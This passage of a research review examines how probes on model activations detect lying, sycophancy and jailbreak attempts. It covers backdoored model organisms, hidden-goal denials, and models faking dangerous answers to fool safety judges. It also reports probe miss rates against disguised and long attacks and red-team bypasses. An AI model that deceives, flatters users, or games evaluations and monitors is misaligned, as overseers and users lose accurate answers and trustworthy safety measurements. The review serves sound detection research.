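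For lies that come from training, *Liars' Bench* includes gender organisms on four base models and checked that they acted on the belief in new situations. In a harder test by Cooney and colleagues, the organism trained to believe that its user was male assumed so 49% of the time. Another type of organism in *Liars' Bench* gives wrong answers when the prompt contains a phrase from a family of triggers. *Liars' Bench* tested it with phrases that were not in the training data, which rules out memorising the exact words but not a reflex to phrases with a similar meaning.

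*Liars' Bench* also counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context, whereas Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying at that moment. The difference matters for a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers but not to free users. The model denies this goal to both groups. Their probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users. The 2% is a serious failure under the *Liars' Bench* definition, which counts the denials to free users as lies. If the model lacks the belief in those conversations, the denials are not lies under Cooney and colleagues' definition, and a good lie detector should not flag them.

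### A checklist for judging a label

Before relying on a dataset of lies, a developer can take a sample of its labels and ask the following questions.

1. Which statement is false, and what shows that the model believes the opposite? If nobody can point to a particular statement, the reply may be misleading without being a lie.
2. Does the evidence come from the same context as the statement? If not, the developer should look for signs that the prompt changed the belief.
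3. Could the check have created the belief? Starting the model's answer with "The answer is" probably does no harm, but supplying part of the answer might. Retraining a model to stop hiding something can also teach it the secret again.
4. Does the behaviour change when the audience's knowledge changes? If it doesn't, the model may be following a reflex.
5. Does the model treat the situation as real? Stage directions in the reply, or an immediate return to its normal identity when told to stop role-playing, suggest that it doesn't.
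6. Does the belief affect what the model does when nobody asks about it?
7. If the label relies on a confession, how often does the same model confess to things that aren't true?
8. Can the detector see the evidence behind the label? If it can, its score will be too high for lies that lack such evidence.
9. If the label is "strategic deception", what shows that the model was trying to cause a false belief, and for what purpose? A knowing falsehood alone doesn't establish this.

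## Testing sycophancy probes

When a model says "I agree", it is being honest if the user is right and it would have given the same answer anyway, but sycophantic if it would otherwise have disagreed. The label therefore depends on a counterfactual answer, which researchers have to establish separately before they can test a probe.

Studies differ in how well they do this. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, asked each model every question ten times without pressure and kept those it got right more than half the time. This filter is loose, because a model that is right six times in ten is often wrong without any influence from the user. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, took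 the model's first answer as the evidence and then had the user challenge it.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) used a different model, GPT-5-mini, to write the first answer, then recorded whether the model under test abandoned that answer when the user objected. The labels show that a reply reverses an earlier answer, but not that the model under test would have given that earlier answer itself.

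### User right or wrong, model agrees or disagrees

A factual test has to vary both whether the user is right and whether the model agrees. Vennemeyer and colleagues arrange the results in a grid. In this example, a user asks what 18 − 12 is and offers an answer.

| | User says 6 (right) | User says 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

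A probe can do well on part of this grid for the wrong reason. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of sycophantic agreements, genuine agreements and correct disagreements. (Incorrect disagreements are rare once researchers have removed the questions that the model can't answer.) These are the AUROCs for ranking sycophantic agreements above the other replies:

| What the probe has learned to detect | Above correct disagreements | Above genuine agreements | Above both |
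|---|---|---|---|
| The model agrees | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The user is wrong | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| The model agrees with a claim it knows is wrong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a test set has no genuine agreements, a probe that detects only agreement gets a perfect score. In deployment, the same probe would flag the model whenever it agreed with a user who was right. The sycophancy probe that Bajwa and Poesio tested on arithmetic may have detected little more than agreement.

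Vennemeyer and colleagues filled the grid with arithmetic and simple facts and computed difference-of-means directions in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The AUROC was only about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, where the directions separated agreement from disagreement but not sycophantic from genuine agreement, much like the first row of the table. It exceeded 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction) and nearly unrelated by layer 25 (0.07). Four other models showed the same pattern.

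So the middle layers contain more than a general signal for agreement. However, the unmodified model almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions, so the researchers presumably supplied the sycophantic replies. If so, the probe may detect that the model is reading an endorsement of a false claim, which could differ from what happens when a model itself decides to defer.

Genadi and colleagues used the models' own replies. They asked Gemma-3-4B questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and then had the user object, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma stayed correct on 31% of the questions, switched from correct to incorrect on 21%, switched from incorrect to correct on 11%, and stayed incorrect on 36%. It therefore gave up about 40% of its correct answers but fixed only about 23% of its incorrect ones.

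The study defines sycophancy as a switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one. The 11%, in which the model gives in to a user who is right to object, would make a good additional test. A probe that also flags those replies has learned to detect changes of answer rather than sycophancy. Baez and colleagues' factual conversations include no such cases, because the user is always wrong.

### Factual deference, opinion-matching and praise

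A model can also be sycophantic when there is no fact to get wrong. It may take a neutral position on modern art and then endorse the user's view, or call an ordinary question brilliant. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise had its own direction, separable by layer 8 and nearly unrelated to both kinds of agreement. Steering the model towards praise hardly changed how often it agreed.

Baez and colleagues compared factual deference with opinion-matching in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated 3,000 conversations of each kind, in which the user pushes back with a phrase such as "No, that's not true". GPT-5 labelled the models' replies, and the researchers kept 1,000 conversations of each kind, half of them sycophantic. They trained a logistic regression probe on each kind and tested each probe on both kinds.

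| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma AUROC | Llama AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Half of each | Factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Half of each | Opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

On Llama, a probe trained on factual deference was not much better than chance at detecting deference on opinions. Training on both kinds solved the problem on both models, so developers should train probes on every kind of sycophancy they want to detect.

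The form of the pressure may matter too. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a small set of early attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) carries the user's stated opinion, while a different set responds when the user only asks "Are you sure?" A probe trained on stated opinions should therefore also be tested on pushback that contains no opinion.

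A probe with a very high score may detect only praise. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write a neutral answer and then rewrite it in steps, three times towards sycophancy and three times away from it. They split the activations into 65,536 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a few active features. They kept the features whose average strength rose steadily with each step. A classifier trained on these features sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, and did at least as well on three new sets of scenarios.

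The most sycophantic rewrites are extreme, and one addresses the user as "Dearest Supreme Being". Across 175 responses, the combined strength of the features had a correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery but only 0.03 with conformity to the user's beliefs. Conformity was lower in the most sycophantic rewrites than in the neutral answers (0.96 against 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4). The correlation with failure to correct false assumptions was also 0.03, although such failures were too rare for a good test. This probe could easily miss a model that calmly accepts a false claim.

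### What a word count can already detect

The most important test of a sycophancy probe is to compare it with a text baseline, a classifier that only counts words, because models often give in using the same few phrases. If the baseline does as well as the probe, a developer has no reason to read the activations. Baez and colleagues trained a text baseline on the replies, with a standard method that gives rarer words more weight.

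| | Word-count AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, factual | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma, factual | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Counting words works so well because Gemma wrote things like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" when it gave in and "Okay, I understand you disagree" when it didn't. GPT-5-mini had also shortened each reply to the part that best showed whether Gemma had given in, which probably made these phrases more prominent.

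An AUROC margin of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small to rely on. Each test set had about 100 conversations, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. Baez and colleagues averaged over five random splits, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

A probe that reliably beats a text classifier by a small margin may not rely on the same words. Suppose a classifier that counts words catches 80 of 100 sycophantic replies and a probe catches 83. If the 83 include the same 80, the probe adds only three. If only 66 overlap, the two together catch 97, though they also raise more false alarms. Developers should measure how much the probe adds to the text classifier, as Parrack and colleagues propose for deception probes.

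Word counts ignore word order, so a probe could outperform them simply because the activations capture more of the sentence's meaning. Even a large margin would therefore not prove that the activations contain hidden information. GPT-5 also assigned the labels from the text of the conversations, so a good enough text classifier could reproduce them without the activations. The margin of 0.08 on Llama's opinions shows only that the probe outperforms word counts, which are a crude measure of what the text says.

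The word-count classifier could also help explain the transfer results. If a word-count classifier trained on factual replies also did well on opinions in Gemma but badly in Llama, the difference between the models might come from their phrasing rather than from how they represent sycophancy internally.

For a fair comparison, the baseline also needs to read what the model read, including the system prompt and the situation, as well as the model's reply. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave a Gemma-2 model system prompts with three motives for agreeing: warmth, a wish for approval and fear of conflict. Probes identified the motive with 100% accuracy, while a language model that judged the replies reached 57.8%. But Gemma had read the system prompt that set the motive, so the probes may have detected traces of the prompt. After removing these prompts and letting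 the situation create the pressure, they still found 96.7% accuracy with probes, but Gemma had read the description of the situation too.

The same caution applies to Genadi and colleagues' probe, which reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15 of Gemma-3-4B. In their examples, the sycophantic reply opens with an apology and the non-sycophantic reply opens with "I understand your doubt, but actually". But a reply can apologise without being sycophantic: after the researchers steered the model away from sycophancy, one of its replies still apologised but then repeated the correct answer. Replies like this would be a good test of whether a probe detects more than the apology.

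As in the steering experiments on deception, the most accurate probe was not the most effective for changing behaviour. Steering with the probe at the layer output, which had scored 99.6%, left Gemma's rate of switching to wrong answers at about 41%. Steering selected attention heads lowered the rate to 34% on Gemma, and from 52% to 25% on Llama-3.2-3B. Steering Gemma towards truthfulness, using a direction from earlier research, improved its accuracy but did not change how often it gave in. Developers therefore can't assume that a truthfulness probe will detect sycophancy.

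### Sycophancy during reasoning

Duszenko's labels do not come from reading the text, which makes his comparison with word counts more informative. He gave four small reasoning models science questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer after sharing something personal. In one, the user's grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, and the user suggested tidal waves as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. For each sentence in the model's reasoning, Duszenko generated 20 completions from just before it and 20 from just after it, and calculated

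importance = share correct without the sentence − share correct with it.

A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, which commits the model to the user's wrong answer, while a sentence with an importance of −0.5 or below commits the model to the right answer. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds of anchor with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%.

Duszenko compared probes with word counts at a lower threshold of 0.2:

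| Model | Probe | Word count |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The 15-point lead on Llama-8B is the best evidence in these studies that a sycophancy probe detects something that word counts miss. However, with only 20 completions on each side, a sentence with no effect would cross the 0.2 threshold by chance about 27% of the time if half of all completions were correct, compared with about 0.2% of the time for a threshold of 0.5. Duszenko also describes balancing the classes across the training and test sets but does not mention keeping sentences from the same conversation in the same set, so the probe may have scored well partly by recognising the conversation.

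On Falcon, counting words detected sycophancy better than the probe did, so the probe missed evidence that was in the text. Falcon combines transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a separate internal state. Duszenko suggests that the evidence of sycophancy is in that state, which his probes did not read. A training problem is also possible, because he reports that probes at layer 34 scored exactly 50% in one analysis and 79.3% in another.

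Duszenko also tested when the tendency appears. Probe accuracy was 55% to 68% at the last token of the prompt and 73% to 78% by the end of the anchor sentence. He concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and is not determined by the prompt. This fits Llama-8B, where accuracy rose from 55.1% to 72.9%, better than Qwen-1.5B, where it was already 68.3% at the prompt and rose only to 76.8%. Accuracy also rose fastest over the last five tokens, when the probe could read most of the anchor sentence.

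Chen and colleagues found that the activations at the end of the prompt already contain the user's opinion. The two findings are compatible because the activations can contain the opinion in every conversation without showing whether the model's answer will agree with it.

### Probes built from personas

Another approach starts from characters instead of labelled replies. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same questions as five sycophantic characters, including a yes-man and a flatterer, and as five blunt ones, including a critic and a skeptic. They averaged the activations for each character and found the direction along which the averages differed most, which separated the two groups cleanly. They repeated the method for deception with eight deceptive and seven honest characters.

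They then scored replies from five deception and five sycophancy datasets along these directions, without training on any of the datasets, and report better-than-chance transfer. They also trained probes using only each reply's positions along the three main persona directions. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on full activations, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Directions built from both sets of characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

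The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. This is consistent with Baez and colleagues' results on Llama. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 replies each, though. With 22 replies, a measured AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of about ±0.19, so the individual comparisons are weak evidence. The characters probably differ in their wording, so this method needs a text baseline too.

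### Whether sycophancy needs a probe

Developers need probes less for sycophancy than for strategic deception, because they can measure sycophancy by asking a model the same questions with and without the user's opinion. These paired questions are enough to compare the sycophancy of two models. Such behavioural tests also work on models whose activations outsiders can't access. For example, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, a 2026 comparison of 106 language models, includes several Claude models.

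Probes are easier to justify in live use, where the developer needs a score for each answer. Asking every question again without the user's opinion roughly doubles the compute, and the opinion can be hard to remove from a long conversation. If a probe flagged 5% of answers and the developer asked again only for those, the extra compute would be about 5%. A probe also gives the same score every time for the same text, while a language model judge's scores can vary.

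A probe could also detect sycophancy before the model finishes reasoning. In the Llama-8B model Duszenko tested, sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning, so a monitor could in principle restart it early. His probes are not yet accurate enough for this. The Llama-8B probe separated sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences with 77.5% balanced accuracy. If it misclassified both kinds of sentence equally often and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in more than 99% of reasoning texts with 20 neutral sentences.

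Probes might also help detect sycophancy in open-ended answers, such as feedback on an essay, which have no answer key. A behavioural test can ask for feedback on the same essay with and without the statement that the user wrote it. Someone then has to judge whether the feedback given to the stated author is kinder than the essay deserves, which is slow and expensive to do for every conversation. Developers could judge a sample this way, train a probe on the resulting labels, and run it on the remaining traffic. They would still need to compare the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels to find out whether using activations improves detection.

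## Testing and running jailbreak and misuse probes

Developers have tested jailbreak and misuse probes more thoroughly than probes for lying or sycophancy, mainly because good test data is easier to get. Reviewers can usually tell from the exchange whether an answer explains how to make a nerve agent. They don't need to establish what the model believes, as they would for lying, or what it would have told a different user, as they would for sycophancy. Developers can also pay people to attack the model, which produces real attacks on demand. Live traffic supplies plenty of harmless examples, because very few users ask for help making weapons.

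The labels are still imperfect. A request to find a program's weak points may come from an attacker or from the programmer who has to fix them. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label their short attacks and similar harmless questions, but still suspect that wrong labels account for some of their probes' errors.

### The high-stakes probe and two-stage monitoring

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues built an early probe for detecting high-stakes conversations. High stakes are a broader target than misuse, since an ordinary medical question can qualify, but as with misuse, a reader can judge them from the text. They trained the probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations and tested it on six datasets that differed from the training data, including medical transcripts and conversations about mental health.

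The mean AUROC was above 0.91, about as good as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Some of the probe's mistakes were crude. For example, it flagged a user who had gone to collect a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

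They therefore built a two-stage monitor, in which the probe scores every conversation and a text monitor reads only those with probe scores closest to the median, where the probe is least certain. They then averaged the two scores. One fine-tuned text monitor did as well reading only the 40% of conversations the probe was least sure about as it did reading all of them. Adding a text monitor that was worse than the probe also gave better results than using the probe alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

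The median rule works because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between the two groups. In live traffic, where perhaps one exchange in 10,000 is a real case, the median exchange is plainly harmless, and the rule would send the text monitor the wrong exchanges. The Google and Anthropic systems use fixed thresholds instead.

### Why the Gemini probes failed on long inputs

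Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes that did reasonably well on short prompts missed most of these requests in very long ones. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, while an attention probe missed 10% and 88%.

The long test prompts had more than 900,000 tokens on average, nearly all of them harmless code, so the few tokens that revealed the attack had little effect on the average across tokens. Attention pooling reduces this dilution but doesn't remove it. If an attention probe gives one revealing token 20,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, that token has about 95% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but about 2% in a 900,000-token prompt.

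One remedy is to use the highest token score instead of an average, so that harmless text cannot dilute an attack. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design does this for several sets of weights and adds up the results. But a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to score a harmless token highly by accident. If this happened to one token in a million, it would affect about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and about 59% of 900,000-token prompts. The probe mentioned earlier that raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts used MultiMax.

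As a compromise, they selected a design that takes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as the score. A short harmful passage can still raise the score, but a single odd token usually has less influence because the probe averages it with its neighbours. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although its training data contained no long prompts.

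Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks, and its overall error was slightly lower than the selected probe's. But training cost 22 times as much because the activations for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a more elaborate variant of MultiMax that performed about as well as the selected probe. Switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design reduced the error about 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 training runs with different starting weights typically did.

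### What a better design did not fix

The new design solved the problem of length, but other differences between the training data and the test data remained.

| Share of attacks missed | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
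| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks newly disguised by another model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error, including false alarms | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe caught nearly all of the publicly known jailbreaks but missed more than 40% of the newly disguised attacks. A developer who tested it only on known jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated its protection against new ones.

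Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a good design. Only 41 of their roughly 3,200 training examples were attacks spread over several turns, so the high miss rate on such attacks is not surprising. They made the tests differ from the training data. For example, they trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They also found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks used requests that appeared in the short training examples, and removed those attacks from the test. Otherwise, the probe could have scored well by recognising requests it had already seen.

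### Pairing the probe with a prompted model

The last row of the table uses the weighting described earlier, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, the selected probe was somewhat worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to look for cyberattacks, but clearly better than the smaller Flash Lite, which scored 3.71%. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running Flash.

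Kramár and colleagues then paired the probe with Flash, using two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash to classify. This pair had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. At the best setting, the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix.

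The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data, which may make the pair look slightly better than it is. But even if the pair is only as accurate as Flash, a developer could afford to run it on all traffic.

Google DeepMind used these findings when it deployed probes against cyberattacks in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, so they don't measure how the deployed probes perform against real attackers. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers, who keep changing their approach in response to the defence.

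### How Anthropic's probe scores an answer as it appears

The Gemini probes score only the prompt. The Constitutional Classifiers++ system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic also scores the answer as the model writes it. It is meant to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they tested a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 on live traffic.

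Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the activations from every layer at each token. In tests on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, a probe on all the layers let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and probes on fewer layers always let more through. Running the all-layer probe still takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on a 27-billion-parameter model it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter text classifier.

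Scoring an unfinished answer makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose that a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent paragraph. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph, since half of the exchanges that start this way have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t in the text a weight in the training loss:

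wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where z̄ₜ is the average of the probe's last 16 token scores. If the innocent paragraph scores −3 and a later harmful passage scores 3, a position in the harmful passage counts about 400 times as much. The probe can therefore score the paragraph as harmless without a significant penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula gives the most weight to any position that scores high, so training strongly discourages false alarms. This is important because a single alarm during an answer blocks the rest of it.

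In use, the system smooths the scores with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight:

sₜ = α zₜ + (1 − α) sₜ₋₁,

where zₜ is the score of the current token and α sets how quickly the average reacts. It has to store only one number between tokens. Suppose that α is 0.1, ordinary tokens score −2 and the threshold is 0. One stray token with a score of 10 raises the average only to −0.8, which causes no alarm. A harmful passage whose tokens each score 3 pushes the average above 0 after five tokens.

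### What the second stage adds

When the running average exceeds the threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Unlike in Google's pair, the probe never blocks an answer by itself, so a high false-alarm rate is acceptable. In the month-long test on live traffic, the system refused only about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalated.

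On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe was almost as good as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than a second text classifier's scores did.

This is better evidence than the sycophancy studies provide that adding a probe to a text classifier can improve detection. But the probe uses activations from a larger model than the text classifier does, so the result doesn't prove that the activations contain evidence missing from the text. A text classifier as capable as Sonnet might catch the same attacks, but it would cost far more to run.

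### Cost, refusals and red-team results

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find one attack that would work on eight questions about weapons. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative compute | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
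|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The new system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Its refusal rate is 0.050%, and how much of an improvement that is depends on the baseline. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.38% for the first version of its system in 2025, but Cunningham and colleagues' version of that older design refused only 0.073%. The two systems in between had slightly lower refusal rates than the new one.

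The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that worked on all eight questions. That is the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems, but the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, they would produce one or none close to half the time. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the second and third systems. The results are good evidence that adding the probe did not seriously weaken the defence, but only weak evidence that it strengthened it.

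A bounty programme can also miss attacks that other people would find. Participants found no attack on the third system that worked on every question, but outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The results for the probe system date from January 2026, and attackers have had time to adapt since, so developers have to repeat the attacks regularly. They also have to test the whole deployed system, because Cunningham and colleagues discovered that bugs in their infrastructure could let attacks bypass the classifiers.

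### Harmful answers that are fake

All of these tests assume that someone can tell whether a jailbreak succeeded. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that look dangerous but are deliberately wrong. In one example, the open-weight model QwQ-32B described how to synthesise two chemicals that do not exist.

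Panfilov and colleagues first gave models a choice between refusing, complying and faking. Some often chose to fake, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did, and the researchers found no clear explanation for the difference. They then told more than 80 models to fake their answers and had eight automated judges score the results for harmfulness. The fakes fooled every judge, including two designed to distinguish accurate answers from merely compliant ones. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an average of 0.91 out of 1.

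A typical grading method helps to explain why. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the first version of Anthropic's jailbreak defence, graders check whether an answer covers the expected topics, uses the relevant terms in context and offers concrete steps. A false answer can meet all three criteria. To recognise that it is false, a judge must know enough chemistry to check it, or someone must try the recipe.

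Panfilov and colleagues therefore trained deception probes using the design from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. On three 32-billion-parameter open-weight models, the probes flagged more than 99% of the faked answers and fewer than 5% of answers to harmless questions. This comparison is too easy, because a probe could separate the two groups by detecting a harmful topic or the instruction to fake.

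A second test controls for both. The researchers took arithmetic problems with checkable answers and rewrote them to involve crimes such as smuggling. They kept only problems that a model had solved in a harmless version, then told the model to answer the criminal version deceptively. Sometimes it followed the instruction and gave a wrong answer, and sometimes it gave the right answer anyway. Both groups of answers involve the same kind of topic and the same instruction.

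| Model | Deliberately wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84 of 85 | 7 of 85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25 of 27 | 15 of 143 |
| Nemotron-32B | 41 of 52 | 8 of 106 |

These counts follow from the published error rates. They are probably somewhat too favourable, because the researchers chose each probe's layer using the same problems. The probes did much worse on smaller models.

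### Counting successful jailbreaks

Faked answers can make a safer model look more dangerous. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to each of two models. The first refuses 90 and gives real instructions for 10. The second refuses 50, fakes 45 and gives real instructions for 5. A text judge that accepts every fake would put the attack success rate at 10% for the first model and 50% for the second, although the second gave real instructions half as often.

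A deception probe could correct most of this error. At the rates measured on QwQ-32B's arithmetic, it would leave about 5 of the second model's 50 apparent successes unflagged, which is close to the number that are real. But those rates might not hold for chemistry, or for models that fake answers without being told to. Developers should therefore report refusals, suspected fakes and apparently real answers separately, and have experts check a sample of the last two.

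A jailbreak probe used as a live filter can treat fake and real harmful instructions alike, because blocking a false recipe for a nerve agent does no harm. But a developer who wants to know how much dangerous help a model gives needs both a jailbreak monitor and some evidence of whether the model is lying.

### Why this success does not carry over to deception

The Google and Anthropic systems show that a company can run a probe on a frontier model's traffic at very low cost, and Anthropic's test shows that it can do so with few refusals. A deception probe would benefit from the same engineering. If lies are rare, developers could also measure its false alarms on live traffic. Its recall would be harder to measure, because the methods that validated jailbreak probes rely on evidence in the text, which a lie may not leave.

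Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to reproduce the scores of a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe in effect learned to make a text-based judgement with less compute. This method can't provide training labels for lies that leave no trace in the text, because a classifier that sees only the conversation would have to give the same label to an honest denial of a hidden goal and a dishonest one.

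A second stage that reads text could make a deception monitor worse. Suppose the probe gives a dishonest denial a score of 4 and the text classifier gives it −6 because the text looks honest. Anthropic's formula would combine these into −0.5, so a monitor with a threshold of 0 would discard a correct alarm. The second stage for a deception probe would need other evidence, such as tool logs or further questioning.

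Developers also can't produce test cases for deception the way they do for jailbreaks. A paid attacker can see from the model's answer whether a jailbreak worked. Developers can instruct a model to lie, but those lies may differ from the ones it would tell to protect a goal of its own.

McKenzie and colleagues left open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from a model's activations. Jailbreak probes can't settle this, because a capable text monitor can usually find the same attacks using more compute. The faked answers are a better test, since the lie can't be detected from the final answer alone. But GPT-5 did about as well as the probes when it read the models' written reasoning, which often included the plan to deceive. The probes also scored the tokens of that reasoning, so they may have relied on the same statements. When Panfilov and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version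 of Qwen3-32B whose written reasoning was unfaithful, the probe no longer gave a meaningful signal.

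## What small-model studies show about frontier models

Google and Anthropic could test their jailbreak probes on their own frontier models. Most published research on deception probes uses smaller models that anyone can download, so a developer has to judge how much of it applies to a frontier model.

### Why researchers use small open models

Outside researchers need a model's weights to record its activations, and the companies with the most capable models usually keep the weights private. Small models also take less compute, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. Cooney and colleagues trained separate probes on 31 models and on each of their 13 model organisms. Researchers can also train a belief into a small model and then check whether the model acts on it, as with the organisms trained to believe their user is a woman.

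Parameter count is a poor guide to capability. Cooney and colleagues rank models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier deception studies used, scores 14, the same as Qwen3 4B, while Qwen3.6 27B scores 46. Even the larger models in older studies are therefore weak by current standards.

### What differs at the frontier

Only the developer can train probes on a closed-weight model or check someone else's claims about them. Frontier models may also work for hours as agents, and whether a model's final report is true may depend on something it did hundreds of steps earlier, but most test sets for deception probes consist of short exchanges. Length already causes problems on open models. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask a more specific follow-up question on BashArena, a benchmark with long agent sessions, because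 general questions raised false alarms.

Frontier models usually reason at length before they answer, and outsiders may see only a summary of that reasoning. Probes have had little training on reasoning text. Only 5.5% of the examples in the FIBS dataset contain any reasoning, because most examples come from models that don't write out their reasoning.

A frontier model may also recognise a test and lie less subtly there than in deployment. Cooney and colleagues know of no study that has looked for this in lie detection. They think the problem may be easier to address than other kinds of test-gaming, because researchers can easily check whether a lie escaped a detector and could train a model to evade the detector as well as it can.

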